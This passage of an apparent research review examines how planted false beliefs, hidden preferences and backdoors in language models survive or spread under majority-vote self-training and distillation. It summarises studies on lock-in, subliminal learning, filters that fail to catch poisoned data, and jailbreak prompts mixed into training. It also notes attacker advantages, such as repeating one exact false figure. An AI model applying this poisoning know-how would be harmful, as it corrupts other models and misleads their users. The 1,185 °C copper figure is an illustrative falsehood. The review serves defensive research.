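In their 2026 analysis of these votes, Wang and colleagues give a formula that distinguishes an unlucky vote from a model that favors the wrong answer. They consider a question with two possible answers, for which the model draws an odd number $m$ of independent samples. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the majority of the samples differs from the more probable answer by chance.

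A model that leans towards the right answer produces a wrong label only through bad luck, with probability $V$. A model that leans towards the wrong answer produces a wrong label unless it gets lucky, with probability $1-V$. The probability $U$ of a wrong label is therefore:

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

A standard inequality for averages of random draws limits the part that depends on luck. If $\rho$ is the probability that a single sample is correct, then:

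$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

As $m$ grows, $V$ shrinks towards zero and $U$ approaches $B$, so only the model's leaning matters.

If the model gives the false answer, 1,185, in 60 per cent of its samples and 1,085 in the rest, the false answer wins 73 per cent of majority votes with nine samples and about 95 per cent with 65. If the model gives 1,185 only 30 per cent of the time, it wins 10 per cent of votes with nine samples and under 0.1 per cent with 65.

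Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Nearly all the majority labels were wrong, yet agreement rose until almost every sample gave the same answer. Accuracy fell to zero, but it had started at only 0.8 per cent, so the rise in agreement is the more informative result.

On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ordinary majority-vote training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent but raised a larger Qwen model's from 72.4 to 76.1. Wrong majorities may not explain all of the smaller model's loss, because a version of the training that Wang and colleagues designed to limit only the damage from unlucky votes raised that model's accuracy to 45.3 per cent.

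### A toy model of repeated selection

A much simplified loop shows how selection changes a belief over several rounds. The model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. A program draws answers in pairs, keeps the pairs that agree, and discards the rest. Both answers in a pair are false with probability $p^2$ and both are true with probability $(1-p)^2$. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of answers that survived, the new probability of the false answer is:

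$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

This squares the odds $p/(1-p)$ in every round. A falsehood that starts above one half has odds above 1, which grow with each squaring until it takes over, while one that starts below one half dies out. A falsehood that starts at 51 per cent would pass 95 per cent in the seventh round.

The threshold of one half depends on correct sources all giving the same answer. They might instead give copper's melting point as 1,085 °C, as the older reference value of 1,083 °C, or as 1,984 °F, and a program that compares numbers would treat these as three different answers. If every false source gives 1,185 °C, the program counts them all together. With several possible answers, each answer's new share is the square of its old share divided by the sum of the squares of all the old shares.

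| The model's starting answers | False answers at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false answer, one true answer | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| One false answer, one true answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| One false answer, three true versions at 20% each | 40% | 57% | 84% | 99% |

The last two rows start with the same share of false answers but have opposite outcomes. In the last row, the falsehood would also win more than nine out of ten ordinary votes with 65 samples, even though most of the model's answers are true. An attacker therefore has a reason to repeat exactly the same figure while varying the text around it. Developers can reduce this advantage by converting answers to the same units and merging those that differ only by rounding.

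In real training, unlike in the toy model, a network doesn't reproduce its training data exactly, training on one question changes the answers to others, and each update depends on a small random sample. Because of that randomness, the answer that is most common at the start sometimes loses to another.

### How early the outcome is settled

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained Qwen and Llama models on MMLU-Pro questions with ten options, where the answer is a single letter. They counted a question as locked in once one letter reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the sets of questions they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had locked in, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them.

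The winner usually emerges long before that point. When two answers start almost level, a few lucky votes can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In one simulated question, the answer that started second won 30 per cent of the time. For two close leaders and small training steps, Hwang and colleagues estimate the chance that the runner-up wins as:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + b}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma}\right)$$

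The function $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The starting lead $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' initial probabilities, $\eta$ is the size of a training step, and $\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise from the votes. If $b$ is zero and the two answers start equally likely, each has an even chance of winning. The trailing answer is less likely to win when the starting lead is larger, and more likely to win when the training steps are larger.

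The remaining term, $b$, exists because all the answers share the network's parameters. When training pushes down the less popular answers, it may also push down one of the two leading answers. This effect is substantial. Without $b$, the formula fitted the results only if Hwang and colleagues assumed training steps 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones.

The other questions in a training run also affect which answer wins. The initial leader won on 68 per cent of questions when 64 shared a run, compared with 83 per cent when each question had its own run. Some of this difference is probably specific to multiple choice, since a push towards the letter B on one question can carry over to the letter B on another. Still, whether a model settles on a contested claim about copper could depend on unrelated questions in the same run.

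For planted beliefs, these results mean the threshold is less sharp than in the toy model. A false answer that starts a close second can still win, and one that starts narrowly ahead can lose. For one Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so early luck could sometimes correct an error. A firmly planted claim has no close rival to overtake it. Hwang and colleagues left out questions on which one answer already had a probability of 95 per cent or more, and they define an answer that strong as locked in before training begins.

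Their predictions require only measurements of the model before it trains on its own answers, so a developer could find the questions where the leading answers are nearly tied and use a limited number of human labels on those. This would help with weakly planted claims but would miss firmly planted ones, because their outcome isn't in doubt.

### Correct answers that disappear

The research on lock-in tracked one-letter answers. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems for which three models wrote out full solutions. They compared the share of correct samples at the start and end of training.

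Pooling the results, they counted 44.5 per cent of problems as reliably solved throughout training, 21.6 per cent as degraded and 0.7 per cent as learned. A degraded problem began with at least half of its samples correct and then lost more than 20 percentage points. A learned problem rose from under 15 per cent correct to at least 50 per cent. They conclude that majority-vote training mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and teaches it almost nothing new.

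The pooled figure for degraded problems depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, 53.8 per cent degraded in that model, against 13.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B accounts for 269 of the 342 degraded cases on MATH-500.

The Llama model's results are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, and say that gains on problems it could already solve hid the damage. But they class only 2.8 per cent of the problems as reliably solved and 0.2 per cent as learned. Gains on so few problems could not offset an average loss of 63 points on more than half of the set. The average accuracy and the problem categories may come from different checkpoints or samples. Qwen2.5-7B shows damage too, so the direction of the effect is clear enough, but its size in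 the Llama model is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues call the early period in which the correct answer can still win votes the *Extinction Window*. Among the problems that the Llama model eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58 per cent of votes near the start of training and almost none in the final third. They track this period with the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps in which the majority answer changed. The proportion of the model's samples that were correct was 41.1 per cent while the flip rate was high and 3.3 per cent after it fell sharply.

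A developer can calculate the flip rate without knowing any true answers, so it could serve as a warning that training is about to settle a disputed question. But it would miss a planted claim that wins every vote from the start.

### When every question gets the same answer

The reward depends only on agreement, so a model could maximise it by giving the same answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and so always matches the majority answer.

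In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on each of three problem sets, rewarding agreement with the majority of 32 answers, and tested it on other problems. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy on the test problems was roughly double its original accuracy. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained with true answers.

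The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply, while the model's self-assigned reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Training for more than two passes through an easier set also led to collapse.

Such a collapse would wipe out a planted belief about copper along with the rest of the model's knowledge, and it would be obvious to anyone who used the model. Stable training is more useful to an attacker. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just 30 problems, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and then stopped changing, because unanimous votes provided no further training signal. Its overall accuracy stayed high. A few locked-in errors among many correct answers would attract little attention.

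*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that overall accuracy is a poor warning sign. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers in a training set with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This resembles training on a majority vote that a wrong answer has won, except that the researchers chose which questions to corrupt. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science still improved on test problems when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, but in mathematics they earned rewards almost as quickly from corrupted labels as from clean ones.

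These tests measured general ability and did not check whether the models still gave the wrong answers they had trained on. A Qwen model could have learned better methods from the corrupted training and also picked up many specific errors.

When Rahman and colleagues used majority votes in place of an answer key, only the models specialised in mathematics improved, though one general Qwen model improved on science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps. The successes with mathematics models may therefore be weak evidence that the method would work for training ordinary assistants on facts.

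### Refusals, harmful answers and uniform wording

Majority voting can reinforce behavior as well as answers. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed jailbreak prompts into a set of mathematics questions and trained five models on the mixture for 250 steps. They measured the percentage of harmful answers to other prompts from the same jailbreak collection. The table gives this percentage before and after training.

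| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour dominates at the start. The results support this well for safe behaviour. In all 12 cases where most answers were safe at first, harmful answers became rarer or stayed at 1 per cent. In the three cases where most answers were harmful at first, the share of harmful answers rose in one, barely changed in another and fell from 74 per cent to zero in the third.

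They attribute this difference to the uniform wording of refusals. The program counted the last token of each response as its vote. Harmful answers end in many different ways, but refusals tend to end in the same few, so in the 74 per cent case refusals could have been the largest single group even though they made up only about a quarter of the responses. The toy model's third row works in the same way, with the planted figure in place of the refusals.

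Adding jailbreak prompts also made the models worse at mathematics, even when it made them safer. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.5 per cent on the mathematics questions after normal majority-vote training, but only 18.1 to 21.7 per cent when the training data included jailbreak prompts. Some models began reusing stock phrases. One often called a question "a classic problem" and answered 0.

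Khattar and colleagues also added 50 ordinary, harmless instruction-following prompts to the mathematics questions, after which the three models they tested complied with more harmful requests. The researchers suggest that rewards for following instructions had made the models generally more compliant. Training on the mathematics questions alone mostly left the models' response to jailbreaks unchanged, which suggests that a loop often has little effect on behaviour unrelated to its questions.

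An attacker who can supply questions for the loop has a more direct method. Khattar and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for harmful content and the solution to a mathematics problem in the same response. Training on these prompts made models more harmful than training on separate jailbreak prompts did. Presumably the vote selected responses by their mathematical answer, and the model also learned the harmful text in them, much as it can learn a false figure from the working for a correct answer.

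### Remedies that use no outside labels

Several methods try to prevent wrong lock-in without an answer key. Lin and colleagues' *TTRL-Guard* changes training in three ways:

- It reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, so that an early lucky vote has less influence.
- During this unstable period, it gives a small reward to any other answer that has at least a quarter of the votes.
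- If a question was once contested and one answer now dominates, it usually skips the update.

On MATH-500, these changes cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent in the Llama model and from 15.8 to 5.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. These percentages include problems with smaller losses that the earlier figures left out. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was higher than with ordinary majority-vote training, by 5.1 points in the Llama model and by 3.2 and 2.1 points in the two Qwen models.

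Most of the benefit comes from keeping correct answers that the model already had. The share of problems that the Llama model never solved fell only from 36.4 to 35.2 per cent, and in Qwen2.5-7B it rose slightly. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when a model initially solves roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the problems.

A firmly planted claim would largely escape these measures. It wouldn't cause the majority to flip, and a true answer with less than a quarter of the votes would receive no reward. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the reward for answers that have never had a competing answer, but this also applies to well-known truths. The reward for minority answers could even help an attacker. If a planted falsehood had 30 per cent of the votes, an ordinary vote would probably remove it, while TTRL-Guard might preserve it for longer.

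Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they used fixed labels, chosen by the original model's majority vote before training began. This stops errors from feeding back into later labels. But if the original model has a planted false belief, the false label stays in place throughout training. They also delayed collapse by keeping only the third of the questions with the strongest majorities. This filter would probably favour questions about a planted claim, because the model answers them consistently.

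The training method from Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness. Once all the samples for a question agree, it stores them. If a later majority disagrees with the stored answer, the method ignores the new vote and trains on the stored samples again. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3 to 58.4 per cent by preventing it from forgetting correct answers. But if the stored answer came from a planted false belief, the method would ignore later majorities against it and keep training the model on the false answer.

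Other proposals try to get more information out of the samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reducing dozens of answers to one label discards correct answers in the minority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that accepts the majority answer only if the majority is strong enough, and also labels some answers as wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward answers that the model was already heading towards in its intermediate reasoning steps. They found that correct solutions tend to settle on their answer sooner than incorrect ones.

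All of these could help with unstable errors, but a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may give it in a large majority of its answers and reason steadily towards it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* brings in evidence from outside the model, so that a true answer can at least be selected when it is in the minority.

### Planting an error and then self-training

The direct test would be to plant a false factual claim in a model, train the model on its own majority answers, and measure its belief in the claim again. A limited search found no such experiment. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) comes closest, but it studies errors in programming rather than false claims about the world.

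The researchers studied mistaken beliefs that the model already had about how Python programs behave, and misreadings of task specifications that they planted by finetuning. They then used a self-training loop in which the model writes tasks, attempts to solve them, and trains on the solutions that match an answer key. They ran this loop several times, changing only where the answer key came from.

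One of the answer keys came from running a program that the model itself had written. This check fails if the model misunderstood the task, though it seems objective because a computer executes the program exactly as written. Suppose a specification asks for the numbers from 1 up to and including 10, and a planted misreading makes the model leave out the last one. The model's program will produce a list that stops at 9, and the key will mark the misreading as correct.

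The researchers found this on every task they audited. Since the key contained the planted misreading, training on it could not make the model's answers more accurate. A majority vote would have the same problem if most samples shared the misreading, but this is an inference from how the two methods work, not an experimental result.

Some beliefs did change in the loop, and the researchers tested whether the corrections had gone too far. They used *neighbours*, which are similar questions on which the old belief gives the right answer. In Python, the remainder `-7 % 3` is 2, but someone used to other programming languages might expect −1. That person would still be right that `7 % 3` is 1, and a good correction should not change this answer.

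Three of the corrected beliefs had a neighbour test, and for each of them at least one training run produced a new rule that was wrong where the old belief had been right. One of these rules appeared in all four runs on task specifications, but only when the key did not share the model's misreading. Another also appeared in a control run, so the correction may not have caused it. A developer who checked only for the original error would have counted all three corrections as successes.

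## How planted content passes into training data written by a model

A self-training loop can reinforce or remove a planted claim only if the claim appears in the generated data. This requirement hinders the spread of most poison, but some planted preferences have passed to a second model through text that never mentions them.

The experiments on this examine whether planted content passes from a poisoned model into the text it writes, and most also examine whether it then passes into a model trained on that text. In none of them did the poisoned model select its own training data.

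### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on datasets in which 2 per cent of the samples were poisoned. The planted content included opinions about Donald Trump and claims that OpenAI is the best technology company and that the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718) is 3.14. Other versions contained backdoors. They then gave each poisoned model questions from other parts of the same datasets and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

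The attack on *e* succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent of direct tests, but Liang and colleagues report that under 0.1 per cent of the synthetic samples (the answers the models wrote) contained planted content. They attribute this mainly to how few questions were relevant to the poisoned subjects, only 0.00 to 0.24 per cent in large sets of about 160,000 to 3.2 million questions each.

The expected number of poisoned samples is roughly:

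$$E = N \times q \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $q$ is the share that are relevant, and $s$ is how often the model answers a relevant question with the planted content. With 100,000 questions and the highest measured share, 0.24 per cent, 240 questions are relevant, so even a model that always repeated the planted claim would produce only about 240 poisoned samples.

The detailed results vary more than "under 0.1 per cent" suggests. The table converts them to a dataset of 100,000 samples.

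| What the share refers to | Share | Number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison in the original training data | 2% | 2,000 |
| Poison in synthetic data, as summarised in the text | under 0.1% | under 100 |
| False value of *e*, planted as plain text | 1.10% | 1,100 |
| False value of *e*, planted as questions and answers | 0.22% | 220 |
| Claim about OpenAI | 0.02–0.06% | 20–60 |
| Backdoors | 0.00–0.45% | 0–450 |

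The false value of *e* spread furthest, perhaps because *e* appears in the solutions to many math problems that aren't about its value. A false melting point could spread through engineering problems in the same way.

These counts are reassuring for general-purpose questions, but a developer might want training data on one field. If 2 per cent of 100,000 questions on materials science involved copper's melting point, the expected count could reach 2,000. The claim's share of the whole dataset may also matter less than its share of the samples on that subject. If 240 samples mention the melting point and 200 of them give the false figure, the false figure appears five times as often as the true one in the next model's training data, however large the rest of the dataset is.

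Once a model always gives the planted answer, only the number of relevant questions limits how often that answer appears in the training data the model writes. Adding more poisoned data then doesn't help the attacker, and Liang and colleagues argue that this is true even at a poisoning rate of 40 per cent. An attacker would gain more by influencing the questions, which is possible when a model writes them from documents the attacker supplied.

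Liang and colleagues also trained five generations of models, each on text written by the one before. The success rate of ordinary poison fell considerably after the first generation. A similar decline may not occur when a developer keeps training the same poisoned model, since the capitals Tian and Rizoiu planted survived further training on text that left out the targeted countries.

Poison designed to spread can overcome low coverage. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the most effective versions put the false value of *e* in 62 per cent of synthetic samples and the claim about OpenAI in 88 per cent. The false claims still appear in plain words in those samples, so someone who knows what to look for can find them.

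### Traits that pass through unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described a way for a trait to spread without any such statement. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). The experiments use *distillation*, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model.

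In the best-known experiment, the teacher was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano told to prefer owls. It continued lists of numbers, and a program kept only the answers made up of numbers and punctuation. The student was another copy of the same model, without the instruction. After training on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Lists from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers told to prefer other animals, had no such effect.

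Harmful behaviour spread in a similar way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had trained on insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed every wrong answer and any sign of harmful intent. Students trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

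This is close to a common form of self-training, in which a developer keeps only the solutions that reach the right answer. An answer key independently checks the mathematics, but it can't detect the trait, because the solutions that carry it are correct.

The trait usually passed only between models with the same starting parameters. The one exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share them. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified version for squared error starts with a teacher and student that have the same parameters. The teacher's parameters then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. If the matrix $J$ records how each output depends on each parameter, the two models' outputs now differ by about $J\Delta_T$. When the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce this difference, its own parameters change by:

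$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and nearly always moves at least slightly with it. This holds even if the training inputs are unrelated to the trait. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the product can be negative. The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass to the student over a full training run.

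Self-training automatically meets the condition of a shared starting point. But if the model that trains on the text is identical to the one that wrote it, $\Delta_T$ is zero and there is nothing new to pass on. The risk is greater when a developer returns to an earlier, clean version of the model and trains it on text from the poisoned one. This could bring back a preference the developer had tried to remove.

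Cloud and colleagues also put the same kind of data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, and the model's preferences didn't shift toward the teacher's. A model apparently can't pick up the trait just by reading the data, so a model filtering its own training data may find nothing wrong with such data.

### How fragile the effect is

The effect is much less reliable in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a finetuning method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In a Qwen model, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves passed most strongly at higher ranks. The preference for dolphins never passed. Very high ranks weakened the effect, and training all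 the model's weights eliminated it.

Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained with Qwen's default instructions named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers when tested with the same instructions and in 13 per cent when tested with none, compared with a baseline of 9 per cent. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

Their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA is probably too strong. OpenAI doesn't publish how its finetuning service works, so they could not test the explanation on the GPT models, where the effect is most reliable. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a small Gemma model after training all its weights, though in most runs the effect disappeared later in training. A self-training loop that updates all the weights may therefore be at less risk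 than the GPT results suggest.

The traits are also simple, such as favourite animals and trees. Nature Asia, summarising the journal paper, reports that the researchers consider this a limitation and that the mechanism is still unclear.

### Filters against a hidden preference

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more ordinary data and tested whether filters could stop it. A teacher with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday instructions. They trained four student models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) on these answers. They measured success by asking each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counting how often it named the target.

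They list 11 defences, although one is a control that removes 10 per cent of the samples at random. The table shows the average success rate for the six defences they tested on all four students.

| What happened to the data before training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of samples | 55.7% |
| Filter for unusually frequent words | 51.6% |
| The same filter, with a clean version of the data for comparison | 52.8% |
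| Language model as judge | 53.3% |
| The same judge, told about the attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase of every answer by another model | 35.9% |
| No poison (clean training data) | 0.25% |

They tested the other five on GPT-4.1 mini only. Four looked for unusual patterns in numerical representations of the samples and left success rates of 30 to 82 per cent. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned samples for the same four targets, an advantage no real developer would have. It reduced the success rate to zero for Stalin but left it at 34 to 56 per cent for the other three.

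The informed judge was told the target and how the attack worked, but it flagged only 1.4 to 5.8 per cent of the samples, even though all of them came from a teacher with the preference. The same approach had caught every poisoned sample in several other attacks, so the judge's weakness alone doesn't explain the result. In the data for Catholicism, it flagged a recommendation of the film *Silence*, which is about Jesuit priests, and an outline for a speech that had a section on spirituality. Most of the other samples contained nothing to flag, such as one in the data for the United Kingdom that correctly converted 15 °C to 59 °F.

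Paraphrasing cut the average success rate by about a third compared with random removal. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which is fair only for the judge. The effect of paraphrasing also varied a lot: in GPT-4.1 mini, the success rate fell from 78 to 24 per cent for Reagan but rose from 36 to 52 per cent for the United Kingdom. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably noise.

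The preference also passed between model families, which rarely happens in ordinary subliminal learning. Text from a Gemma 3 teacher raised mentions of Reagan to 74 per cent in a Llama model and 96 per cent in a Qwen model, but only to 6 per cent in a Gemma 4 model. With clean training data, the rate was zero in all three. The theorem about shared parameters can't explain transfer between families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects during pretraining. If so, the samples carry traces of meaning that are too faint for a judge to recognise in any one answer.

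### Audits after training

Because the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the preference for Reagan in the trained models. In the simplest audit, which worked best, they asked a model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was or where its loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of a poisoned model, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean one.

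The audit was much less useful for identifying what was wrong. GPT-5 identified the problem as steering toward a target in 0 to 60 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40 per cent. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model questions another over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. Having the model complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Direct questions and sentence completion both worked less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

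A developer running a self-training loop could still ask these direct questions after every round and compare the answers with an earlier version's. This might reveal a new preference even when no training sample looked suspicious.

### Why the percentage of poison matters

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. By contrast, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, however large the dataset was.

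This is reassuring about attackers on the web, who can rarely control a large share of the training data, but less so about training on a model's own text. A planted fact appears only in answers to relevant questions, but a preference could leave traces in every answer the model writes. If it does, the share of poisoned samples is close to 100 per cent, as in Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, without further effort from the attacker.

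Mixing in other text should then weaken the attack. Draganov and colleagues found that clean data could do this, but the developer needs a large supply they can trust. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which subliminal learning nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without the preference.

### When clean data strengthens poison

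*Homeopathic Learning* describes an exception to this. Clarke and colleagues trained a student, a Qwen model, on 5,000 number lists that a teacher instructed to answer in German had written for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and the student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that a teacher without the instruction had written for other users, the student answered in German in 72 per cent of tests that mentioned Michael and in none that didn't.

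The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned. It was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. Training mostly links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The model predicts that the share of the trait that passes to the student is:

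$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of an identical task. The constants were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the measured 0 and 72 per cent is weak evidence for the explanation.

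Clean data strengthened the effect only under certain conditions. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the students never answered in German. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers also removed the effect, and replacing half of them weakened it. Adding trusted text is therefore still a sensible remedy for a preference without a trigger. If there is a trigger, very similar clean text may do harm, and varied text seems safer.

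The result also limits what a developer can learn from testing one batch of data separately. Testing the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would have found nothing, even though they planted a backdoor once the clean lists were added. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen by accident when a developer combines text from several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its field could act as the trigger, and the student might show the trait only in that field.

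### Why a small pilot can miss the trait

A developer might test a small sample of generated data before producing the full amount. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this test. The researchers gave teacher models preferences for 16 animals and 16 plants, one at a time, and trained student models on different amounts of number-only text.

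For each animal or plant, they measured how much more a student favoured it than a matched student whose teacher had no planted preference. They then subtracted the largest such increase for any alternative:

$$\Gamma = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{\text{others}} \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

A positive $\Gamma$ means that the intended preference grew more than any other. This was true for only 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the number rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000. In smaller runs, an intended preference for tigers could appear in the student as a preference for lions, and several plant preferences appeared as one for ferns. A developer who tested only for tigers after a smaller run might have concluded that nothing had passed to the student.

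The increase came from new examples rather than from longer training. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of unique examples but fixed the total at 60,000 training rows, more unique examples still gave a stronger effect. Transfer between model families was noisier, and without the matched students, the planted trait would have been hard to separate from other differences between the models.

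Harmful behaviour also increased with the number of training examples. Students of a teacher given an "evil" instruction gave unsafe answers in 11 per cent of tests after 10,000 examples, 23 per cent after 20,000 and 34 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2 per cent for the control. A pilot with a quarter of the data would have shown about a third of the final rate.

### What checking individual samples can catch

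For a later model to learn the false melting point in the ordinary way, some samples must state 1,185 °C or give an answer that depends on it. Someone with a reliable handbook can find the error in those samples. None of these studies tested whether a specific false fact can also pass through unrelated text. The nearest results concern more general tendencies. Training on the output of Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher increased false statements on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2 per cent. Draganov and colleagues used covert data to make a Llama model claim to be smarter than other models or people. It did so in 100 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent after clean training.

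Fact-checking may miss a planted preference because no sentence has to state it. Suppose the attacker wants models to recommend one copper supplier. The poisoned model could write thousands of accurate answers about wiring, cookware and coins without naming any supplier, and a fact-checker would correctly approve them all.

The preference might be detectable only across many samples. If a word appears in 1 per cent of clean answers and 1.2 per cent of poisoned ones, its presence in a single answer is very weak evidence of poisoning. In 50,000 answers, the expected counts are 500 and 600, and random variation would usually change them by only about 22. The difference would be clear if the developer had clean answers to the same questions for comparison.

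Developers can know that a dataset is unusual without knowing which samples to remove. If a word appears more often than usual, most of the answers containing it would have contained it anyway, and deleting them all would remove only one of what might be hundreds of small differences. Draganov and colleagues built a word filter using a clean dataset for comparison, but it mainly picked out features such as code formatting, and the preference survived. A developer who finds such a shift may do better to discard the whole batch and regenerate it with a model they trust.

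## Hidden triggers under safety training and self-training

A self-training loop cannot check a backdoor's false answers if its questions never contain the trigger. Suppose a poisoned model gives copper's melting point as 1,185 °C only when the prompt contains a certain product code, and correctly gives 1,085 °C otherwise. If the loop's questions never include the code, all 32 sampled answers are right, so a majority vote keeps them, as would a check against an answer key. The false figure never appears, so the loop neither accepts nor rejects it.

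Training on those answers still changes the network's weights, so the backdoor might fade as a side effect. Researchers have mostly studied this fading under ordinary post-training, on text the poisoned model did not write. The experiment closest to a self-training loop used image classifiers.

### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

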